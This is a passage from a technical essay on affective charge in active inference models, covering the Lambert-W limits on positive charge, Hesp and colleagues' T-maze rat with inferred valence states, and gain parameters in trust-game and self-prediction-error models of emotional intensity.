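Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The limit is 0.28β for two policies, about 1.10β for ten, 1.38β for the sixteen policies of the T-maze, 2.63β for a hundred, and only 10.5β for a million. Each added policy therefore raises the limit by less than the one before. The modeller chooses the number of policies, but the slow growth comes from the form of the equations.

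Rewriting affective charge in terms of the policy beliefs alone shows why good news has a limit:

AC/β = entropy of prior beliefs − entropy of posterior beliefs − D_KL[posterior ‖ prior]

In the example with good news, this is 0.365 − 0.098 − 0.069, or +0.198. With bad news, it is 0.365 − 0.325 − 1.602, or −1.562. Entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are never negative, so a positive charge, relative to beta, can't exceed the agent's starting entropy. If the agent was already sure of its plan, that entropy is close to zero, so evidence confirming the plan produces almost no positive charge.

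The equation also shows what Hesp and colleagues mean by writing that affective charge "lends a sign to otherwise unsigned divergences". The divergence between old and new policy beliefs is positive whether the news is good or bad. The sign of affective charge shows whether the agent's beliefs moved towards policies that its action model rates highly.

### What happens when the agent recalculates its beliefs

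So far, the agent has computed the charge once, using its original precision. With ten policies, the charge could be 1.10β, and subtracting that from β would make β negative. A negative precision would make the agent prefer its worst policies, so a single pass can't be the whole procedure.

Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022) teach the usual procedure in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, and their *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts* include a short program for it. The program recalculates both sets of policy beliefs at the new precision, recomputes the affective charge (which it labels the "expected free energy prediction error"), and moves beta halfway towards the value that the formula gives. It repeats these steps sixteen times.

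Recalculating makes the two earlier results less extreme. The good news now gives a charge of +0.15 and a precision of 1.17, and the bad news gives a charge of −1.34 and a precision of 0.43.

It also gives a simpler limit on precision. When the procedure settles, the charge can be at most w = W((n − 1)/e) times the updated beta, rather than the original one. The updated beta must therefore be at least β/(1 + w), so precision can rise by at most a factor of 1 + w. This maximum is 1.28 for two policies, 2.10 for ten and 3.63 for a hundred. An agent reaches it when every worse policy trails the best one by exactly the original beta and the evidence rules them all out.

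In the example in Smith and colleagues' program, precision starts at 1 and settles at about 1.24, well below the limit of 1.72 for five policies. One policy has a G of 9.51, and the other four have a G of about 12.5. The observations fit the best policy and one of the others equally well, and count against the remaining three by about 15.3 nats each. The agent had already put 83% of its belief in the best policy, so the evidence couldn't raise precision much. Even if the observations had ruled out all four alternatives, precision would have reached only about 1.30.

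If each update starts from the beta that the previous one left, successive charges add up to the first beta minus the last. Beta has to stay above zero, so an agent that starts with a beta of 1 can never accumulate a net charge of more than +1. Joffily and Coricelli's valence has the same property, with free energy in place of beta. But in their model a single moment of pleasure could be arbitrarily intense if free energy fell fast enough, whereas here each positive charge is also limited.

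### How far bad news can go

The largest negative charge is the highest G minus the average G under the prior beliefs, with no Lambert function involved. It is limited only by the spread between the best and worst G, which a modeller can widen in two ways.

One option is to make preferences stronger. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand in C has a log preference of −6.9, and one with a probability of one in a million has −13.8. If two policies were otherwise equal, the one certain to lead to the second outcome would have a G 6.9 nats higher than the one certain to lead to the first. A preference probability of exactly zero would make G infinite.

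The other way is to have the agent plan further ahead. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), a policy's total G is the sum of its G values at each future step, up to the planning horizon. If one policy does worse than another by 2 nats at every step, the gap is 4 nats over two steps and 100 over fifty. Planning further ahead also creates more policies, which raises the positive limit, but much more slowly. With four moves per step, fifty steps allow about 10³⁰ policies, but the positive limit is only about 64β.

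The imbalance in affective charge arises because an agent already expects to follow its better policies, so an engineered agent with the same equations would have it too. Shulman and Bostrom, by contrast, attribute the imbalance between pain and pleasure to evolution. The imbalance in affective charge is relevant to suffering only if the size of the charge tracks how strong a feeling is.

Reaching a very negative charge also takes strong evidence. The evidence in Smith and colleagues' example has a strength of 15.3 nats. With beta at 1 and a gap of 10 nats, evidence that strong for the worse policy overturns the agent's preference and produces a charge of −9.95. With a gap of 20 nats, the same evidence is too weak to overturn the preference, and a single pass gives a charge of only −0.18.

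But recalculating greatly changes the result in this second case. The small negative charge lowers precision a little, so G counts for less against the evidence. This makes the worse policy more plausible, which lowers precision further. The process settles only when the charge has reached about −15.4 and precision has fallen to 0.06, even though there has been no new observation. Something like this might be a useful model of panic, though the equations don't show that people panic for this reason. A modeller's choice between one pass and sixteen can therefore change the apparent intensity of an emotion by a factor of more than eighty.

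### How habits loosen the limit on good news

Once an agent has habits (E), its prior policy beliefs become softmax(ln E − γG). An agent with a bad habit can expect to follow a poor policy, so it has more to gain when evidence turns it towards a better one.

The limit on positive charge keeps its form. If h is the probability that habit alone gives to the best policy, then

largest positive AC = β × W((1/h − 1)/e)

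With equal habits across n policies, h is 1/n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With unequal habits, even a two-policy agent can have a high limit. If its habit gives the better policy a probability of 1%, its charge can reach 2.63β, the same limit as an agent with a hundred policies and no habits. If that probability is one in a million, the limit is 10.5β.

Agents get the strongest positive charges when they have bad habits that turn out to be unnecessary. A commuter who always takes a slow road would get a larger charge from finding a faster one than a commuter who had been weighing both roads. This seems plausible as a description of relief or liberation, but it is a poor way to design a happy agent, because the modeller has to give the agent a strong tendency to do the wrong thing first. Joffily and Coricelli's model has a similar problem, since its agent has the most pleasure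 ahead of it when its initial beliefs are bad.

Habits have no comparable effect on negative charge. They can change how negative the charge can get by drawing the agent towards its best policies or away from them, but its magnitude still can't exceed the spread of G.

### A different update can remove positive charge altogether

All these limits assume that beta changes by the difference between two averages of G. Donnarumma and colleagues use the same prior for precision but update it differently:

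γ = 1 / (β + average of −ln P(policy))

P(policy) is the policy's probability before the agent considers how well the policy fits the observations, and the average is weighted by the posterior beliefs. Since a probability can't exceed 1, −ln P is never negative, so precision can't exceed 1/β.

For the two policies with G = 1 and G = 3, this rule gives a precision of 0.86 after the good news and 0.34 after the bad news, both below the starting value of 1. The agent still ends up more confident after good news than after bad, but it can only lose confidence relative to where it started. Affective charge defined as the fall in beta would therefore never be positive under this rule.

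Donnarumma and colleagues weren't modelling emotion, and their results about planning don't depend on this. Still, two closely related schemes with the same prior differ in whether an agent can have a positive charge at all. The limit of β × W((n − 1)/e) therefore applies to one particular update, not to active inference in general. Other modellers set the range directly. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) allows beta only five values between 0.5 and 2, though it uses the name "affective charge" for a different signal.

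### Which quantity could stand for intensity

Hesp and colleagues designed their model to explain valence, so it doesn't define a measure of intensity. The two obvious candidates are the size of the affective charge and the level of precision.

Charge and precision differ most when things go badly. Starting from a beta of 1, charges of −10 and −100 leave the agent with precisions of 0.09 and 0.01. The second charge is ten times as large, but the precisions are only 0.08 apart because precision can't fall below zero. If precision measured intensity, an agent would feel less as its confidence collapsed, and almost nothing in utter despair. The model's form sets no upper limit on precision, since a modeller can start the agent with as small a beta as they like, but a single update can multiply precision by no more than 1 + W.

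The size of the affective charge is zero when confidence doesn't change, which is a more sensible zero point. But it shares a weakness with the rate at which free energy falls, because both are zero for an agent whose misery is exactly what it expected. One possible answer is the upper level of the model, where a negative valence state can persist.

Neither candidate passes the test of units. Multiplying beta and every G by ten leaves the product of precision and G unchanged, so the policy beliefs don't change either. In the example, this scaling gives the policies G values of 10 and 30 and a starting beta of 10. The good news then gives a charge of +1.98 instead of +0.20, and the bad news gives −15.6 instead of −1.56. Beta moves to 8.0 or 25.6, also ten times its earlier value. The scaled agent therefore chooses each policy with the same probability as the original after every later update,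 although its charges are ten times larger and its precision is ten times lower.

G is measured in nats, which fixes the numbers within a model if the modeller doesn't add a multiplier, but this scale is a convention. No experiment on the two agents' behaviour could show which of them had the larger affective charge, so a claim that one feels ten times as strongly as the other would need some other support.

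Dividing the charge by the value of beta at the start of the update solves this problem. AC/β is +0.20 for both agents after the good news and −1.56 for both after the bad news. The ratio depends only on the agent's policy beliefs before and after the evidence, and on its habits if it has any. It still responds to real differences in what is at stake. If the gap in G doubles from 2 to 4 while beta stays at 1, the worst possible value of AC/β falls from −1.76 to −3.93.

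The logarithm of the ratio of updated to starting precision is, like AC/β, independent of units and zero when confidence doesn't change. The two measures always rank changes in the same order from negative to positive, but they differ on how much more intense one change is than another. A change with an AC/β of −100 is ten times as intense as one of −10 by that measure, but less than twice as intense by the logarithmic measure, with magnitudes of 4.6 and 2.4. Nothing in the model favors either measure, so choosing between them would require people's ratings of their own feelings.

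Comparing agents by affective charge raises the same problem as comparing them by entropy. An agent with a thousand policies and no habits can reach an AC/β of 4.42 in a single pass, while one with two policies can reach only 0.28. The model doesn't determine whether the first agent can feel pleasure sixteen times as intense or just has more alternatives to rule out.

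## A simulated rat that infers whether it feels good or bad

A single affective charge lasts for one update, but someone who has had a run of bad luck can stay low for hours. To represent that, a model needs a state that persists from one event to the next. Hesp and colleagues include a hidden valence state at the upper level of their model, which the agent infers about itself. The state is either "positive" or "negative", and the agent estimates the probability of each.

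### Two states and two values of beta

The positive state has a beta of 0.5 and the negative state a beta of 2.0, giving precisions of 2.0 and 0.5. The two levels exchange information only at the start and end of a trial. At the start, the agent's belief about its valence state sets the precision with which it compares policies. At the end, the affective charge from the trial is evidence about which state the agent is in. A run of positive charges makes the agent believe it is in the positive state, so it begins the next trial more committed to the policies its model favours.

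The upper level also includes two kinds of uncertainty. Each valence state brings its own beta with probability 0.97 and the other state's beta with probability 0.03. The agent also assumes that its state can change between trials, from positive to negative with probability 0.2 and from negative to positive with probability 0.3. Bauermeister's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, reuses these probabilities and prints them in tables in an appendix. The first table has 0.3 where it should have 0.03, which must be an error because the probabilities in each column have to add up to one.

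Hesp and colleagues treat affective charge as evidence about valence, not as valence itself. The agent weighs this evidence against what it already believed, so it can receive a negative charge and still conclude that its state is positive. Later papers often shorten this account to the claim that valence is the change in confidence. Pattisapu and colleagues write that the model defines valence this way, and *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* gives a similar summary. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* is closer to the original when it describes the direction of the charge as an observation for the higher level.

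### Sixty-four trials in a maze

The simulated rat is in a T-maze with a cue, food in one arm and a shock in the other. The rat's preferences make food e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as a neutral outcome and a shock e⁻⁶ (about 1/400) times as probable, so food and shock are 10 nats apart.

These preferences make guessing a bad idea. Choosing an arm at even odds gives an average log preference of −1 relative to a neutral outcome, and the rat must be more than 60% sure of the food's location before entering an arm is better than a neutral outcome. The shortcut, going straight to an arm without reading the cue, requires even more confidence. Suppose the cue is perfectly reliable, a trial has two moves, and the rat stays in whichever arm it enters. Reading the cue first then gives food once, for a score of 4. The shortcut gives either food twice or a shock twice, which averages 20p − 12 if the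 rat gives the food's location a probability of p. Ignoring information gain, the shortcut is better only when p exceeds 80%.

The food was on the left for the first 32 trials and on the right for the other 32. At first the rat was unsure which policy was best and kept checking the cue. It inferred a negative valence state, which Hesp and colleagues interpret as anxiety. Around trial 16, its valence turned positive and it started taking the shortcut to the left arm. On trial 33 it went left again and received a shock that it had thought very unlikely. Its valence became negative again and it went back to checking the cue. It took about 22 trials after the switch to start taking the shortcut to the right, longer than the first time, probably because it had 32 trials of misleading experience to overcome.

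Hesp and colleagues also compared the rat with an agent that lacks the upper level and so has no valence state to adjust its starting precision. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022), the paper that grew out of the thesis, describes this work and says that the agent with valence states finds better plans, while an agent without them repeats the same actions after its environment has changed. The equations suggest a milder difference, because even an agent without an upper level loses precision within a trial when the evidence goes against its plans. But it can't carry that lower precision into the next trial, so any caution it learned from a shock disappears before it chooses again.

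The simulation shows that an inferred valence state can produce a sensible pattern of caution and boldness. It is less informative about how strong a feeling is, because the rat's valence has only two possible values.

### How far the starting precision can move

Hesp and colleagues call the precisions 2.0 and 0.5 upper and lower bounds, but these bounds depend on the parameter values the modeller chooses. Changing the two betas from 0.5 and 2.0 to 0.1 and 10 would widen the range of precision from fourfold to hundredfold without changing any equations.

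With the published settings, two kinds of doubt keep the rat from reaching either bound at the start of a trial. Even if the rat is certain it is in the positive state, its expected beta is 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 2.0, or 0.545, so its precision is 1.83 instead of 2.0. The state may also have changed since the last trial, so however certain the rat was when that trial ended, it begins the next with a 30% to 80% probability of being in the positive state.

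| What the calculation includes | Lowest starting precision | Highest starting precision |
|---|---|---|
| The two betas alone | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| The 0.03 uncertainty | 0.51 | 1.83 |
| The 0.03 uncertainty and the switching probabilities | 0.65 | 1.21 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the switching probabilities. Lowering both to 0.01 would widen the range again, to between 0.52 and 1.79. So a rat that expects its moods to last can start a trial with much more extreme precision than one that expects them to pass, even if both rats have the same two betas.

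The upper level alone can produce an expected precision between 0.65 and 1.21, assuming that the rat averages beta across the two states. If it averaged precision instead, the range would be 0.97 to 1.67. Hesp and colleagues plot the rat's expected precision over the 64 trials, on top of its beliefs about valence. If the rat averages beta, any point on that curve outside 0.65 to 1.21 must include updating within a trial.

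The narrower range has a modest effect on behaviour. Suppose the shortcut scores 1 nat better than the best alternative and the other policies are negligible. The rat would give the shortcut a probability of 66% at the lowest starting precision, 0.65, and 77% at the highest, 1.21. At precisions of 0.5 and 2.0, it would give the shortcut 62% and 88%.

The bounds of 0.5 and 2.0 describe the precision the rat can expect before anything has happened to it, but its precision can cross either one once a trial is under way. Suppose a rat has two policies, with G = 1 and G = 3, and starts at a precision of 0.65. If an observation favours the worse policy by 4.2 nats, a single pass of the update gives a charge of −1.47 and lowers the rat's precision to 0.33, which is below the lower bound. An agent with five policies and no habits can multiply its precision by up to 1.72 in one update, which would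 take it from 1.21 to 2.08, above the upper bound.

### How much one trial can change the rat's valence

To turn a charge into evidence about valence, the rat compares how well each state's prior belief about precision fits what happened in the trial. Once the terms common to both states cancel, the evidence for a state is

evidence for a state = β_s / (β_s − AC)

where β_s is the beta of that state, 0.5 or 2.0. The formula follows from the gamma distribution. A charge of AC multiplies the weight of each possible precision γ by e^(AC × γ), so a positive charge favours high precisions and a negative charge favours low ones. The evidence for a state is the average of this factor under that state's own prior.

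Hesp and colleagues don't report the limits that follow from this formula, but they are easy to derive. Dividing the evidence for the negative state by the evidence for the positive one gives the factor by which a trial multiplies the odds of being in the negative state:

4 × (0.5 − AC) / (2 − AC)

| Affective charge | State it favours | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | Negative | 3.9 to 1 |
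| −10 | Negative | 3.5 to 1 |
| −1.56 | Negative | 2.3 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Negative | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0 | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| +0.2 | Positive | 1.5 to 1 |
| +0.4 | Positive | 4 to 1 |
| +0.49 | Positive | 38 to 1 |

However large a negative charge is, one trial can shift the odds towards the negative state by at most a factor of 4, which the 0.03 uncertainty reduces to about 3.6. So although negative affective charge has no fixed limit, charges of −10 and −100 have almost the same effect on the upper level. The form of the equation guarantees a ceiling on the shift, but the ceiling's height depends on the chosen betas. Before the uncertainty is applied, it equals their ratio, so betas of 0.1 and 10 would raise it to a factor of 100.

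A contented rat is therefore hard to upset in a single trial. If it begins 80% sure that its state is positive, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of positive, and the worst possible charge makes them even. A second charge of the same size would leave it 77% sure that its state is negative. If every trial were as bad as possible, its belief at the end of a trial would level off at about 88% negative, because before each trial the rat allows for the chance that its state has improved. A more ordinary setback, with a charge of −1, would leave the contented rat 67% sure that its state is still positive.

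For positive charges, the formula has no such ceiling. The evidence for the positive state grows without limit as the charge approaches 0.5, where the average becomes infinite. At 0.6 the formula gives −5, an impossible value for evidence. This happens because the positive state's prior falls off too slowly at high precisions to offset the growing weight that the charge gives them.

An agent with four policies and no habits can produce a charge that large. In the most negative starting state, where beta is 1.53, a charge of 0.5 would only have to raise precision from 0.65 to 0.97. The formula could therefore fail when a rat that expects the worst gets very good news, which is when one would look for the most intense relief. Making the positive state more positive lowers the charge at which the formula fails. With a beta of 0.1 for that state, it would fail at a charge of 0.1. To allow for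 stronger good feelings, a modeller would have to change the two betas and also either limit the charge or replace the formula.

### A confident rat receives little charge from good news

The belief that sets the starting precision also changes how much charge the next event produces. The table compares a rat in its most negative starting state with one in its most positive, using the two policies (G = 1 and G = 3) and the good and bad news from the earlier example. Each charge is computed in a single pass.

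| Starting state | Starting β | AC from good news | AC from bad news | Bad-news AC divided by starting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative | 1.53 | +0.35 | −1.47 | −0.96 |
| Most positive | 0.83 | +0.14 | −1.55 | −1.87 |

The same good news produces less than half as much affective charge in the confident rat as in the anxious one, because the confident rat already expected to follow the better policy. As the upper level learns, it therefore damps the charge from good news, but not from bad news. The negative charge is slightly larger for the confident rat, and about twice as large when divided by starting beta, which makes the measure independent of units.

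Hesp and colleagues found that whenever the rat in the maze was already sure of the best policy before a trial, its beliefs after the trial agreed, except on trial 33. The damping must therefore have kept its affective charge near zero on most of the trials in which it confidently went straight to its food, even though the model labels these trials positive.

In this model, a long stretch of good fortune therefore makes the rat less certain that it feels good. A charge of zero is no evidence for either state, so if nothing else informs the upper level, the switching probabilities pull the probability of the positive state towards 60%. To keep that probability at 76% at the end of each trial, the rat would need a charge of +0.2 on every trial, and to keep it at 93% it would need +0.4. So in the simulation's positive phases, either some charge remains or the probability of the positive state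 is not far above 60%. People do get used to good fortune, so the result isn't absurd, but it comes from two numbers in a table that nobody fitted to how quickly people adapt.

### Three candidates for intensity

One could treat the probability of a valence state as the strength of the feeling. Bauermeister and Lanillos come close to this with an agent that can look in a mirror, at a wall or at a video of another face, and that prefers to see itself smiling or neutral. The valence in their graphs is the probability of being in the positive state. When it goes above 70%, the simulation makes the agent's true mood happy, and when it goes below 30%, sad. Bauermeister and Lanillos acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary. In one run, the agent starts out sad but only weakly aware of it, goes to the mirror and sees a frown that it didn't expect, and its valence drops. In another run, it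 is well aware of its sadness and avoids the mirror for longer.

But this probability measures how sure the agent is of what it feels, not how strong the feeling is. Someone can be certain of being mildly pleased, or unsure whether the turmoil they feel on leaving home is mostly good or bad. The model has only one positive state, with no mild or ecstatic versions, so a probability of 95% can only mean near-certainty about being in that state. A modeller could add more levels, as *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* does with five values of beta, but the level would then represent strength and the probability would still measure certainty.

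The probability passes the test of units, because the evidence formula depends only on the ratio of the charge to the beta of each state. Its zero point is less satisfactory, because a probability of 50% might mean no feeling, mixed feelings or not knowing, and the rat's valence drifts towards 60% when nothing happens.

Starting precision is no better than precision within a trial as a measure of how strong a feeling is, because both would make misery the rat's weakest possible feeling. One could instead measure how far precision is from a neutral value, but the modeller would have to choose that value, and the largest possible distance would still depend on the two betas and the switching probabilities.

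That leaves the size of the affective charge, which can at least be large for both good and bad news. Hesp and colleagues suggest instead that extreme values could be a source of arousal. On this view, the agent infers its valence from the sign of the charge, while the size reflects how activated it is. Trial 33 would be a moment of high arousal, and a familiar walk to the food would be pleasant and calm.

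The proposal has the advantage of allowing for unpleasant states with little activation. An agent whose misfortunes had become predictable could be fairly sure that its state was negative while its charges stayed small, which resembles the stillness of deep grief. But the model would then have no quantity to represent how intense the grief is, because the charge would be small and the probability of the negative state would only measure certainty.

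Events in the maze limit the charges this rat receives, but an agent that imagines events could generate its own. In *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) built an agent that searches through possible futures. Its affective states change with its beliefs about how those futures would affect its later beliefs. With some parameter settings, the agent dwells on a situation until unlikely but aversive and arousing possibilities come up, and they compare this to anxiety brought on by imagination. If this agent weighed its charges by the same evidence formula as the rat, each imagined disaster would shift its odds by a factor of at most 4, but several in a row could still leave it nearly as sure of a negative state as if the disasters had happened.

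Hesp and colleagues also discuss whether valence has one dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant, or two that can vary separately. Their rat has one in practice. The probabilities of its two states add up to one, so becoming surer of the positive state makes it less sure of the negative one. To represent strong mixed feelings, such as the bittersweet feeling of watching a child leave home, a modeller would have to give the agent two separate hidden states, one for how good things are and one for how bad, and a rule for how they jointly set a single policy precision. If their effects on precision cancelled, an agent with strong mixed feelings would behave the same as an agent with none.

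## Agents with an adjustable gain on affective signals

Hesp and colleagues' rat has no setting that scales all of its affective charges. The rat's policies, its current beta and the evidence determine the size of each charge. But some people seem to react more strongly than others to the same event, and the simplest way to build that difference into an agent is to multiply its affective signal by a constant, or gain. An engineer who wanted a mind with stronger feelings than ours would probably try this first.

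In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea give their agent an adjustable gain on affective signals. The agent plays a trust game with four partners and keeps a separate gain parameter, beta, for each, so it can commit more firmly to its plans for some partners than for others.

### The trust game

In each round, the agent has 10 units and can invest up to 5 with a partner. If the partner cooperates, the investment triples and the two split it evenly, so the agent gains half a unit for every unit it invested. If the partner defects, the agent loses its investment. Within a single round, investing therefore yields an average gain only when the chance of cooperation is above two thirds.

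Each partner is a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or a random player, and its stance towards the agent is trusting, neutral or hostile. The agent has to infer the partner's type and stance from what the partner does. Large investments tend to make a partner more trusting, and small ones tend to make it hostile. The partners follow a script and have no beliefs or plans.

After each response, the agent computes an affective charge:

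AC = α × ln(p / 0.5)

Here p is the probability the agent had assigned to the response, and α is the gain. The original affective charge measures how evidence moves an agent between better and worse policies. This version compares the agent's prediction with chance, so it is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5.

The table shows the charges for an agent that knows its partner's type and stance for certain, calculated from the response probabilities that Shah and Pashea chose.

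| Partner | Chance of cooperation | AC if it cooperates | AC if it defects | Average AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting cooperator | 95% | +0.64α | −2.30α | +0.49α |
| Trusting exploiter | 70% | +0.34α | −0.51α | +0.08α |
| Neutral random player | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile exploiter | 10% | −1.61α | +0.59α | +0.37α |

A hostile exploiter that defects as expected produces almost as much positive charge as a loyal friend that cooperates as expected. An agent that invested 5 units with this exploiter every round would end each round with 5.75 units on average, compared with 10 if it invested nothing, yet its average charge would still be positive. Its charge turns strongly negative when the exploiter is unexpectedly kind.

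Shah and Pashea don't offer this as a model of pleasure, and it would be a strange one. They say their affective precision concerns how strongly beliefs about a partner guide the agent's plans, and they set felt valence aside. The model is useful here because its gain is explicit and it separates confidence from reward more cleanly than the rat's maze does.

### Confidence follows predictability

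The charge changes the agent's beta for that partner. Beta can be 0.5, 0.67, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, and the agent holds a probability for each value. In every round, it first moves some of that probability to neighbouring values, because its confidence might have changed. It then multiplies the probability of each value by e^(AC/β), where AC is the charge, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A positive charge makes low values of beta more probable and so raises policy precision, which equals a baseline divided by the average beta.

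Across 30 simulated runs, precision had a partial correlation of −0.660 with the surprise of the partner's responses and 0.094 with the agent's payoff. Each correlation controls for the other signal and for how often the agent met the partner. The confidence interval for payoff runs from −0.112 to 0.291, so precision and payoff may be unrelated. The correlation with surprise is expected, since surprise drives the update. Shah and Pashea present it as a check that the link holds when the agent also chooses its own partners and plans. When they pooled the evidence from all four partners into one shared beta, this correlation weakened to −0.454.

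Another simulated agent updated its betas as usual but kept its policy precision fixed. Its betas moved about as much as the full agent's, but the entropy of its policy choice was 0.770 nats higher. The full agent's entropy was 6.887 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 980 of the 5,184 possible plans. Without the affective mechanism, the equivalent number was about 2,100. Payoffs were slightly higher with the mechanism, but the difference could easily be zero.

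The agent with fixed precision has charges and betas much like those of the full agent, but they don't affect what it does. This makes it difficult to treat the size of the charge as the intensity of a feeling, because the agent would then have strong feelings that make no difference to its behaviour. If intensity requires an effect on behaviour, charge alone can't measure it.

In another set of runs, one partner started as a trusting exploiter and turned hostile at round 31. Shah and Pashea found that confidence from the earlier rounds could keep influencing the agent after the switch. The table also suggests that, oddly, the betrayal would eventually raise the agent's average charge. Before the switch, an agent that understood this partner would average +0.08α per round. The first defections afterwards would each bring −0.51α, but once the agent had worked out that the partner was now hostile,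 its average would rise to +0.37α, more than four times the earlier figure.

### The limits on charge

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the charge can't exceed α × ln 2, or 0.69α. It has no lower limit in general, because ln(p / 0.5) falls without bound as p approaches zero. But in this game, every partner cooperates with a probability between 10% and 95%. The agent uses the same probabilities in its own model, so p stays between 0.05 and 0.95, and the charge stays between −2.30α and +0.64α.

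The ceiling comes from the form of the equation, but the modeller's choices partly determine its height. Partners here have two possible responses, so the model compares each prediction with a probability of 0.5. If they had ten, and the modeller compared each prediction with an even guess among the ten, the ceiling would be α × ln 10, or 2.30α.

As in the original model, bad news can produce a larger charge than good news. But while the rat gets used to good news, Shah and Pashea's agent gets its largest positive charge when it is already almost certain, and gets it again every round. If a trusting cooperator stayed trusting for 200 rounds, an agent that understood it would accumulate a charge of about 99α, and the total would have no limit in a longer game. The agent's starting point limits both Joffily and Coricelli's net valence and the rat's net charge.

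An agent whose predictions are accurate also can't have a negative average charge, however its partners treat it. The average charge is α(ln 2 − H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, and H never exceeds ln 2 for a two-way prediction. The charge could stay negative on average only if the agent's model stayed wrong.

Both results depend on comparing every prediction with a coin toss. Shah and Pashea note that the agent could instead learn a baseline for each partner. If that baseline were the surprise the agent expects from the partner, an accurate agent's charges would average zero, so good fortune could not keep producing charge as it can with the coin-toss baseline. The largest possible positive charge would fall to 0.28α, reached when p is 0.78. The same 0.28 limits the original charge for two policies and a beta of 1, because the two formulas then have the same form.

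### What raising the gain does

Nothing in the model limits α. Doubling it doubles every charge, so if the size of a charge were the intensity of the feeling, an engineer could make the agent's feelings arbitrarily strong by raising α.

Precision responds much less to the gain. Shah and Pashea tried eight gains from 0.05 to 8.0 and measured the difference between the highest and lowest average beta in a run. This swing grew about sevenfold, from 0.097 to 0.675, as the gain grew 160-fold. Part of the swing at the lowest gain may be unrelated to affective charge. If an agent starts certain that beta is 1.0 and receives no charge, the leak between neighbouring values gradually spreads its belief over all five values and moves the average to about 1.1, a swing of about 0.1.

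The five values also mean that average beta must stay between 0.5 and 2.0, so precision must stay between half and twice its baseline. Shah and Pashea write that this grid "bounds the precision dynamics" and describe it as a modelling choice. With a high enough gain, a run of responses that the agent thought only slightly more likely than not would push beta close to 0.5. Raising the gain further would then increase the charge but have almost no effect on precision.

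The rat's evidence formula breaks down at a charge of 0.5. The grid avoids this because it has only five values of beta, so nothing can become infinite and the agent can handle a charge of any size.

Gain has its largest effect on how quickly confidence changes. Before any leak, one response multiplies the odds of the lowest beta against the highest by (p / 0.5)^(1.5α). The next table applies this formula to an agent that is certain it is playing with a trusting cooperator.

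| Gain (α) | Expected cooperation favours high precision by | Unexpected defection favours low precision by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 3 | 18 to 1 | about 32,000 to 1 |

In the rat model, one trial could shift the odds towards the negative state by a factor of at most 4, while good news could shift them the other way without limit. In this model, the limit applies to good news instead, and bad news can change the agent's confidence without limit.

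Like the original charge, this one fails the test of units, because multiplying α, the five beta values and the baseline precision by ten makes every charge ten times larger without changing any of the agent's choices. As before, dividing by the average beta removes the problem, but the result still rises in proportion to the gain if the five beta values stay fixed.

### Gain as emotional reactivity

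In *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026) review 31 studies of how emotional reactivity relates to personality. They divide reactivity into sensitivity (how readily something sets off an emotion), intensity (how strong the emotion is) and persistence (how long it takes to fade).

Of these three, α is closest to intensity. It multiplies every charge but doesn't change which responses produce a positive charge, a negative one or none, so it doesn't lower the threshold for reacting. A separate parameter, the rate at which belief leaks between neighbouring values of beta, controls persistence. The measured swing depends on all of these and on the agent's starting point. In Shah and Pashea's betrayal runs with a gain of 3, the swing was 0.556 for agents that began cautious and 0.459 for those that began confident. With a gain of 0.1, the figures were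 0.302 and 0.173. Someone who measured only the swing could mistake a cautious start for a higher gain.

A single gain also can't represent people who react strongly to one kind of event and weakly to another. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that neurotic people respond more to attempts to put them in a bad mood, and extraverts more to attempts to put them in a good one. Separate gains for positive and negative charges could capture this difference, and would let an engineer directly adjust the imbalance between good and bad news. In this game, a positive gain about 3.6 times the negative one would make the largest positive and negative charges equal in size.

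But α may not represent feeling at all. It affects behaviour only through beta, as a learning rate for confidence. In this model, a person who revised their trust quickly and calmly would have a high α, and so would someone who was devastated by every betrayal. Fitting the model to choices in a trust game would give a value of α for each player, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two people. The researcher would also need the players' own ratings of their emotional reactivity. The Perth Emotional Reactivity Scale, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, would suit this because it measures the three parts of reactivity separately for positive and negative emotions.

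### Gains on errors about oneself

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, apply a gain to a different signal. Their subject is emotion between two people who are interacting, and hyperscanning means recording both of their brains at once. They adapt an equation for valence from Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*:

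valence = a × self-prediction error × self-relevance + b × remembered valence

Both papers write α and β for a and b, but this β is unrelated to precision. Self-prediction error is the distance between what a situation implies about a person and what they expected it to imply. A man who thinks of himself as a patient father would have a large self-prediction error if he shouted at his son. Remembered valence comes from similar past situations.

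Hinrichs and colleagues describe an agent with a higher value of a as more emotionally sensitive to surprises. The weight b, between 0 and 1, carries mood forward and also affects how strong a feeling can get. Suppose the same event adds 1 to valence each time, and remembered valence is the previous valence. Valence then rises towards 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is 0.5 and 100 when b is 0.99. An agent that carries more of its mood forward can therefore reach a much more intense state, even if it reacts no more strongly to each event. Neither paper sets a maximum for the error, its relevance or a, so valence has no ceiling.

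The equation has a sign problem. Jiang and Luo say that a close match with expectations may bring confidence or pride, and a mismatch guilt or shame. But the equation measures mismatch as a distance, which can't be negative, so with positive weights and relevance, a larger mismatch raises valence. If a were negative, guilt would be unpleasant, but no event could contribute more than zero, so a perfect match would bring no pride. The equation needs a baseline that represents an ordinary amount of error, which the coin toss provides in Shah and Pashea's model.

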